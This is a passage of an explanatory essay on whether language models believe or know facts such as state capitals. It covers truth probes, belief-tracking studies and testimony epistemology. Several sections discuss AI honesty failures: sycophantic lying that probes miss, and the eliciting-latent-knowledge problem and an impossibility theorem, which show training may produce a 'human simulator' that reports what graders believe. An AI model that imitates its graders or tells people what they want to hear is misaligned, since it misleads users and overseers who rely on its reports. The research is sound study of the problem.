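- The information is in the activity at the end of the sentence, when it might be clearest at the word that completes the claim.

The paper's own probe examines every word and combines three classifiers, one each for true, false and neither. It did better than the two-answer probes, which often confidently called statements about invented places true or false, and it also outperformed them on subjects it had not trained on. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites.

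A third answer helps identify gaps in a model's knowledge but does little to separate truth from common opinion. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough. By that definition, "Houston is the capital of Texas" would count as true for a model trained only on atlases that named Houston as the capital. The invented names may also be easier to recognise than real gaps in a model's knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want further tests with more natural examples.

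### Darwin and the aether

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) narrowed the claims for truth probes. It found that a probe's accuracy depends on which layer of the model it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes in early layers were almost perfect on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" but got nearly all the negated versions backwards. This problem largely disappeared in the middle layers. The probes were reliable mainly when the model had to recall a fact, and failed when it had to work something out, such as how many cities on a list are in Germany. They therefore work best on statements like "Austin is the capital of Texas".

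*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generally transferred well between definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Probes trained on all of these together did well, so a general truth direction seems to exist alongside narrower ones.

None of these experiments separates truth from belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by using beliefs that people have since given up. For fifteen characters, including Charles Darwin, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The direction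 that separated the two groups in Llama 3.3 70B was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probe therefore doesn't seem to detect whether people once believed a statement.

The model's statements in character also differed from the probe's readings. After the researchers trained Llama on 300 answers in a character's voice, it imitated that character convincingly. But on the probe's scale, the character's false beliefs moved only 5 per cent of the way from the model's average false statement to its average true one. When challenged, the model maintained such claims only 14 per cent of the time.

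This is good evidence that models do not treat everything people have said as equally true. But modern writers overwhelmingly deny that the aether exists, so a model that tracked informed opinion today would give the same results. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is. A test with present-day beliefs would need a list of false things that informed people now believe, and anyone who could write that list would no longer believe them. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before physicists gave up the aether, and see whether a probe groups the claim that it exists with true statements or false ones.

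### Rewarding the answers people judge true

After next-word training, developers reward a model for good answers. These rewards should discourage it from saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but they leave it unclear whether the model learns to say what is true or what its graders believe. Suppose the graders learned at school that the capital of Burundi is Bujumbura, and mark "Gitega" wrong. A model that always names the true capital loses a mark, while one that names whatever city its graders believe to be the capital gets full marks. If the graders make no mistakes, both models get full marks, so the marks give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

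In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that the model has but that is hidden from the people questioning it. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and its trainers reward it when their camera shows the diamond in place. A thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The system may have enough information to tell that the diamond is gone, but the trainers see the photograph and reward the system anyway.

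The trainers might therefore teach the system to answer questions about the diamond. Astral Codex Ten describes two things the system could learn to be. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own information implies. A "human simulator" reports what it predicts a person watching the camera footage would believe. The two give the same answers when people can see what has happened, but different answers when the thief has fooled them.

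Christiano's group considered about a dozen remedies and found none fully satisfactory. One was to favour the simplest way of answering. If the system already has information about where the diamond is, reporting it should be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. But the system might represent the room so differently from people, perhaps atom by atom, that translating this into human terms would be more complicated than the imitation. This seems a smaller problem for state capitals, since a model's notion of a capital has to fit the way people write about capitals.

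### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most likely. A football referee who relies on good linesmen and repeats their one mistaken call is honest but not truthful. A very capable system with enough information will be both, so rewarding correct answers looks like a way to get honest ones. In plain words, the theorem is:

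1. The trainers reward an answer if it matches the grader's best guess.
2. The grader's best guess is always right during training.
3. In at least one situation outside training, it would be wrong.
4. The training method is indifferent between systems that earn the highest possible reward in training.
5. So the method may produce a system that gives the grader's best guess instead of an honest answer.

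The proof compares an honest system with one that imitates the grader. Both earn the highest reward in training. They differ only in situations that training never included, and by the fourth assumption nothing in the method favours the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that each question asks for the value of one thing, that the system and its developers divide up the world in the same way, and that the system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.

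The result is worse if the grader makes mistakes in training. A second theorem shows that if these mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to earn the highest reward imitates the grader. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because no system can predict them.

The main theorem shows that training may go wrong, not that it will or how often. It depends mainly on its fourth assumption, which real training methods probably violate by favouring some solutions over others. The theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest systems, but nobody has shown that current methods do. It also covers only methods that depend on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers might use a model's internal activity to give it better feedback, and a truth probe is an obvious candidate. But people have to label the statements used to train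 the probe. "True" and "what the labellers judge true" agree on all those statements, so the probe could have learned either.

### A pupil and her marks

A teacher who marks a test on capitals faces the same ambiguity. The girl gets full marks whether she writes the true capitals or the ones she thinks her teacher believes are correct. If the teacher still thinks Burundi's capital is Bujumbura, and the girl knows better but cares mainly about marks, she will write "Bujumbura". Likewise, a creationist pupil in Stella's class could give the answers about evolution that Stella marks as correct without believing them.

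The theorem applies less neatly to the girl, because its fourth assumption is doubtful for her. She came to school with habits she had not learned from being marked, perhaps including a dislike of saying what she thinks is false. She also had feedback that no grader controlled. When she looked in the tin for biscuits, whether she found any did not depend on pleasing her father. By the time anyone marked her geography, she could already understand that a teacher might be wrong.

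Developers can give models some feedback that does not depend on graders' opinions. For example, a computer can run a program that a model has written and test whether it works. But the tests may miss a fault, and someone has to choose them. For most questions about history or geography, the reward still depends on a person's judgement, a reference work or another model.

The teacher can also look for evidence outside the test. If the girl writes "Bujumbura" in class but tells a friend that the capital is really Gitega, she evidently separates the true answer from the one that earns the mark. A similar remark from a model would be weaker evidence if graders had rewarded the model for such remarks. Asking the model whether it is being honest has the same weakness, since a system that imitates its graders would also answer yes.

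## Whether human and model beliefs have the same standing

The woman who answers "Austin" and the language model that gives the same answer both got it from other people. If people can know a capital from testimony, it seems unfair to deny that a model can. But a belief's epistemic standing, or how good a candidate for knowledge it is, depends on its justification, reliability and openness to correction. The woman's and the model's beliefs could be similar in one of these respects and very different in another.

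### The argument for parity

The case for treating them alike runs as follows:

1. The woman has never checked that Austin is the capital of Texas. She relies on what other people said and wrote.
2. A model that has trained on text has not checked it either, and it also relies on what people wrote.
3. In both cases, most of the reports came from people who were right.
4. If two believers get the same answer in the same kind of way from equally good reports, their beliefs have the same standing.
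5. So the woman's belief and the model's belief have the same standing.

Owain Evans makes a version of this argument using Fermat's Last Theorem. When someone asked GPT-3.5 whether the theorem was false, it immediately answered "No". Evans is confident that the model had not evaluated the proof first, but most people who would give the same answer have not evaluated it either. He thinks models are in this position more often than people, because they recall many more facts.

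Evans also roughly describes how a model could do better than most of the people it learned from. Each training document counts as a vote for an answer, and documents resembling the question count for more. Further training then adds weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. He admits that this is too simple, since models can also solve elementary arithmetic problems they have never seen. But voting explains how mistakes could cancel out. If 101 people choose independently between Austin and Houston, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting makes things worse when most people are wrong. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, as might happen with Canberra and Sydney, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

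On this view, the model has wider support for "Austin" than the nine-year-old girl, who had one teacher. It is more like the grown woman, who has seen hundreds of datelines and addresses, although many of the model's documents are copies of each other. Critics of the parity argument can accept all this, but they deny that the woman and the model got the answer in the same kind of way.

### Whether a model believes anything

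The woman's belief can be compared with a model's only if models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that bare language models do not. In his example, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He thought that something counts as a belief about the world, in the full sense, only if its holder can revise it in light of evidence from the world.

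Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion about some models but not others. They first reject an easy argument for belief. A model can correctly name the capital of France, so it seems to know the capital, and anyone who knows something believes it. But people can also learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, and the snow knows nothing about animals. Hofweber and colleagues then grant that a model's internal states represent the world, which is as disputed as whether its words refer, and argue:

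1. Truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. Next-word training adjusts a model's internal states only to predict text.
3. A state that represented the world falsely but predicted the text well would do everything this training requires.
4. So truth is not the standard for these states, and they are not beliefs.

They compare belief with imagination. A man who wrongly believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, which he would not have made by only imagining it.

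The argument applies only to models trained solely to predict the next word. Hofweber and colleagues think that if developers then reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire truth as their standard and become beliefs. Giving the model a camera could have the same effect, and so could training it on text that developers chose because it was true. On this account, the assistants that most people use may well have beliefs.

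What training rewarded is an uncertain guide to whether something has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues raise the objection that graders reward what they believe to be true, so a model's standard may be the graders' opinion rather than the truth, as it is for a pupil who cares only about her marks. But a pupil who learns the state capitals only for the marks still believes that Austin is the capital of Texas. Natural selection did not reward human brains for being right about state capitals, yet people have beliefs about them.

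If models do have beliefs, researchers need a way to measure how strong they are. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a claim is true and adding up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to "yes". They do the same for "no" and ignore every other reply. Suppose a model gives replies that mean "yes" a total probability of 0.72 when someone asks whether Austin is the capital of Texas, and replies that mean "no" a total of 0.08. The remaining 0.20 goes to evasions and changes of subject. The strength of its belief is then:

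0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90

This assumes that the model answers honestly, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Truth probes use a model's internal activations rather than its answers, but they cannot yet separate what the model treats as true from what people commonly believe.

Some users may not care whether the model has beliefs. Stella's pupils seem to learn about evolution from a teacher who does not believe in it, and people could learn the capital of Texas from a model in the same way. Their belief could then be knowledge even if the model had no beliefs.

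### Telling a belief from a fact

Donald Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be false. Few psychologists would conclude that a three-year-old who fails the Sally-Anne false-belief test has no beliefs, but Davidson's view gives a reason to ask how well models distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected 500 true statements from ten subjects, such as geography and law, and altered each slightly to make a false one. They put the statements into thirteen kinds of question. In one kind, a user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The right answer is "yes", whatever the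 medical facts, but GPT-4o replied that it could not determine the answer.

The models confirmed that the user held a belief 92.1 per cent of the time on average when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. The figure for false beliefs was 80.7 per cent when they belonged to someone called James or Mary. If the models simply lacked a concept of false belief, they should have done equally badly with James and Mary. They may have tended to correct the user's mistake instead of answering the question. For example, a user who wrote that he believed Houston was the capital of Texas, and asked whether he believed it, might have been told that the capital is Austin.

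An expanded version of the study, published in 2025, covered 24 models. The newer ones were right about other people's false beliefs 95 per cent of the time but about the user's only 62.6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was right about the user's false beliefs 14.4 per cent of the time. These figures describe the models of early 2025 and may not hold for the several generations released since.

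How confident the speaker sounded also influenced the models. Suzgun and colleagues found that models were more likely to confirm a true statement if the user began it with "I know that". The researchers treat this as a possible weakness, since the words add no evidence about the subject itself. But a hearer has some reason to accept "I know that Austin is the capital" more readily than a bare "Austin is the capital", because people who say they know something risk their reputation if they are wrong.

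### What counts as knowing

Many researchers have counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may continue this sentence with "Berlin" but answer "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A person who gave both answers would seem not to know the capital.

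Fierro and colleagues took five philosophical definitions of knowledge and worked out what each would require of a model. The strictest counts a true belief as knowledge only if the believer also accepts everything that follows from it and nothing that conflicts with it. A small version of Llama 3 failed this test. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. A looser definition requires only that the relevant conclusions mostly turn out right, and by that definition the model's belief that platypuses are mammals counted as knowledge. Many people would fail the strict test too, since they learned at school that mammals do not lay eggs and heard about the platypus later.

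They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said that language models know things now and 54 per cent said that they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent saying no, a difference of one person in a group of about 38. Both groups were more likely to say that models could know things in theory. On that question, 24 per cent of philosophers said yes and 33 per cent said no, while 55 per cent of computer scientists said yes and 21 per cent said no.

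Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know things. They disagreed more about what knowledge is. About half of the computer scientists accepted that true belief is enough for knowledge, and about half of the philosophers rejected this. The most popular definition in both groups was that a belief is knowledge only if it comes from an intellectual virtue, such as a concern for the truth. By that definition, Ruth would know the capital but a pupil who guessed it would not.

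The survey covered the models of 2024, so it is out of date, and a vote among experts cannot settle the question anyway. But it suggests that some people who disagree about models would agree about what the models do and disagree only about the word "know".

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do certain tasks, such as answering a question or translating a sentence. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, which draws on an organised picture of things and how they affect each other. A model might acquire some worldly knowledge too, if such a picture helped it enough with its tasks. The experiment in which Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin is slight evidence that this happens, because Claude used a step that it could apply to other states.

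This proposal is useful because it makes the difference one of degree, but it doesn't fit the woman's case neatly. Her knowledge of cities and governments is worldly, since she has lived in a city and paid taxes to a government, but she knows little more about Austin in particular than how to answer a question about it. Budding takes a different middle position, on which a model can have tacit knowledge of a capital. Neither concept determines whether the model's answer has any justification, which is the subject of the next objection.

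### Saying how one knows

When someone asks the woman how she knows, she can at least say she supposes she learned it at school. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that full knowledge requires this kind of reflection, in which a person understands why a claim counts as true or, failing that, keeps judging how reliable her sources are. Hila thinks models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but have no reflective justification of their own.

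The woman also does badly on the first of Hila's requirements because, like most people, she has forgotten her evidence. She does better on the second, since she could say that schools generally teach the right capitals and that a joke placemat would be a poor source. A model can produce the same sentences, but this matters only if they are evidence of how the model came to its answer.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it describes must be one of the statement's causes. Šekrst studied what small open models wrote about being conscious. The standard denial that they are conscious was almost absent from the huge body of text the models first trained on, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers chose later.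 When Šekrst asked one of these models to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. The "I" in the diary does not seem to refer to the model, and the denials are better evidence of what the example conversations contained than of the model's inner states.

These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants have, and geography is a different subject from consciousness. The conditions still apply to a model that writes "I learned this from encyclopedias". That sentence is good evidence only if encyclopedias affected the model's answer and the model wrote the sentence because of that effect. The woman's "I learned it at school" easily meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because she may have only inferred that she learned it there. If so, her inference at least draws on memories of going to school.

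Evans accepts that models may be less aware than people of why they make a claim. He also notes that if a model gives its reasons only after answering, those reasons did not produce the answer. Reasoning that comes before the answer is more likely to have produced it, though the model does not always follow it. A model with a search tool can do better still, and better than most people could for something they learned at age nine, by linking to the page where it found the capital. The user can then check whether the page supports the answer.

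### Taking responsibility

The girl could hold her teacher responsible if Austin turned out not to be the capital, but nobody can hold a model responsible in this way. It can write an apology, but it has no reputation of its own to lose and has not failed in any duty. Reynolds argues that a model trained on text acquires the products of testimony without taking part in it. The model is neither a hearer who trusted somebody nor a speaker who takes responsibility for what it says.

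On Richard Moran's assurance view, humans and models differ seriously, both as sources and as believers. A user who reads "Austin" on the screen has nobody's assurance, unless the developer's counts. The model received no assurance either, because the people who wrote its training text were addressing human readers.

But the boy who overheard the lesson from the corridor also had no assurance, and he still seemed to learn the capital. A believer also doesn't need to be responsible for her beliefs in order to know something. A three-year-old who hears that her grandmother is coming on Sunday can know it, though nobody would blame her if it were false. Responsibility may matter more for its effects. A teacher who has to face her class again has a reason to look up the answer and to correct it if she was wrong. Developers also have some reason to correct their models, since customers can leave,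 but a single mistake about a state capital is unlikely to lose them many customers.

### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds asks what happens when an answer and the world come apart, and distinguishes two ways in which the facts can influence an answer.

For more than a century, editors have corrected atlases, teachers have marked wrong capitals and clerks have returned letters that went to the wrong city. The surviving text is more accurate as a result, and a model trained on it benefits without doing any of this work. But the model benefits only if people were correcting the text against the facts. Propagandists also revise each other's work carefully, to keep it in line with the party. A model could learn an equally consistent account from them, and it would be false wherever the party's account was.

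The second way is live correction, which requires a route by which a new mismatch can change the answer now. Reynolds lists five things that such a route needs. If Texas moved its capital, the woman would need all of them:

- **Access.** News of the move has to reach her.
- **Detection.** She has to notice that it conflicts with what she believes.
- **Independence.** The news must not simply repeat the source of her old belief. Another copy of her school atlas would be no help.
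- **Attribution.** She has to work out which of her beliefs is wrong.
- **Uptake.** She has to change her answer.

If one of them is missing, the others achieve nothing. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly signals when the readings drift, but the staff ignore every signal, so the readings stay wrong.

Live correction is a property of the whole system, which includes the model, the prompt, any search tool and any person who reviews the answers. A user can correct a model in conversation, but the correction usually lasts only for that conversation. The model itself does not change, so the next user gets the old answer unless the system stores the correction and loads it again. The correction may also fail within the conversation. Suzgun and colleagues told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.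 This was true but happened after the model's training, and GPT-4o relied on its outdated information even though it only had to say what the user believed.

Developers give a model live correction during training when they reward it for writing programs that work. Once training ends, the model keeps what it learned but no longer receives that correction. A model that learned arithmetic this way still cannot tell whether today's sales figures are right.

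Reynolds predicts that adding a route will help only with tasks that need it. A search tool should improve answers that depend on records but do little for questions that require examining a particular patient. Researchers have not yet run the tests he proposes. If he is right, state capitals are an especially good subject for models with search, because the best evidence for a capital is a legal text, which a model can retrieve.

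A defender of parity can rightly point out that the woman's live correction also comes from testimony. She would learn from journalists that the capital had moved, not by looking at Texas. Her advantage over a text-only model therefore has little to do with direct experience of the place and comes from still living among people who tell her things.

### The day a capital moves

Suppose Texas moves its capital to Waco at noon on 1 July, after a campaign that began in May. The woman pays no attention to Texas politics and sees the news on her phone at half past twelve. Helen, who sat next to her in the geography lesson, is spending the winter at an Antarctic station that lost its radio link in April. A text-only model finished its training in January and has no access to anything newer. A second copy of the model can search the web.

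At a quarter past twelve, the woman, Helen and the text-only model would all answer "Austin" and be wrong. The model with search might be the first to get it right. By evening the woman would say "Waco". Her old belief was as well founded as Helen's, but she had a way to learn of the change.

Helen still answers "Austin", and so does the text-only model. Both got the answer from good reports, neither has reasoned badly, and no news can reach either of them. Parity is most convincing here because this is the closest match between a person and a model. Helen knows that she is cut off, so she cannot argue, as the woman could in June, that she would have heard of a move. If pressed, she might say that Austin was the capital when she left. A model can also learn from its training that its information ends at a certain date, and can add this to its answer. Such a warning is honest and useful, but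 nobody could learn from it that the capital is now Waco.

Helen's belief and the model's differ in how they can later be corrected. If Helen's radio works for five minutes and a colleague tells her that the capital is now Waco, she will remember it the next day and can check it when the link returns. If a user tells the text-only model the same thing, it may answer correctly until the conversation ends. It might also answer "Houston" if a prankster told it to, because it has no newer information to check either claim against. Helen will see the new capital on the news when she comes home in October, but the model will keep answering "Austin" unless someone updates it.

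The model with search answers "Waco" if everything works. It may not search at all, because a question about the capital of Texas looks like one it can answer from memory. If it does search, it may give thousands of old pages more weight than the few new ones that name Waco, or the search tool may use an index from last month. Reynolds calls a search "decorative" if it runs without supplying the record that the task needs. The woman's route can fail too, for instance if she takes the headline for a joke.

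State capitals hardly ever move. No American state has changed its capital since Oklahoma did in 1910. Added up across the states, that is more than 5,000 years without a move, so the chance that Texas will move its capital in a given year is probably well below one in a thousand. A text-only model that is a year out of date is therefore almost as likely to be right about the capital as one that is current. It is much more likely to be wrong about the governor's name, even if it learned that name from equally good reports.

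It is debatable whether a model needs live correction to know the capital on an ordinary day. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The woman would pass this test, because she would have heard if Texas had moved its capital. The text-only model would fail, because it would still have believed the old answer if the capital had moved after January. But Helen would fail too. If Nozick were right, she would have stopped knowing the capital when the radio broke in April, and could have known it again in May if somebody had repaired it. Most people would say that she knew it all along, until the capital moved. Lacking live correction is therefore a weakness in the model's position, but it does not by itself show that the model doesn't know the capital on a day when nothing has changed.

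The views about testimony have different implications for the evening of 1 July. Austin is no longer the capital, so Helen and the text-only model cannot know that it is, but their belief could still be justified. The table assumes that models can have beliefs, so anyone who agrees with Shanahan about bare models would reject the text-only column. "Evidence-based" covers reductionists and others who hold that a belief's justification depends on the evidence its holder has.

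| View | Woman with news: "Waco" | Helen, cut off: "Austin" | Text-only model: "Austin" | Model with search: "Waco" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilist | Knows, because news reports of this kind are usually right | Justified but wrong: a good lesson and a sound memory usually give the right capital | Justified but wrong, for much the same reason as Helen | Knows, if it reliably finds and uses current pages |
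| Evidence-based | Knows: she has the report and good reason to trust the news | Justified but wrong, and less sure than before because she knows she is cut off | Doubtful, because it may have no access to what supports its answer | Knows, if the pages in its prompt count as evidence that it has |
| Non-reductionist | Knows: she understood the report and had no stronger reason for doubt | Justified but wrong: memory preserves her right to rely on her teacher | Justified only if training on text counts as understanding and accepting what people say | Knows, if it understands the pages and the older ones give it no good reason for doubt |
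| Assurance | Knows: the journalists vouch for the report to their readers | Justified but wrong: her teacher gave her an assurance that was good at the time | No justification from assurance, because nobody was addressing the model | No justification from assurance, unless the writers of the pages were also addressing models |
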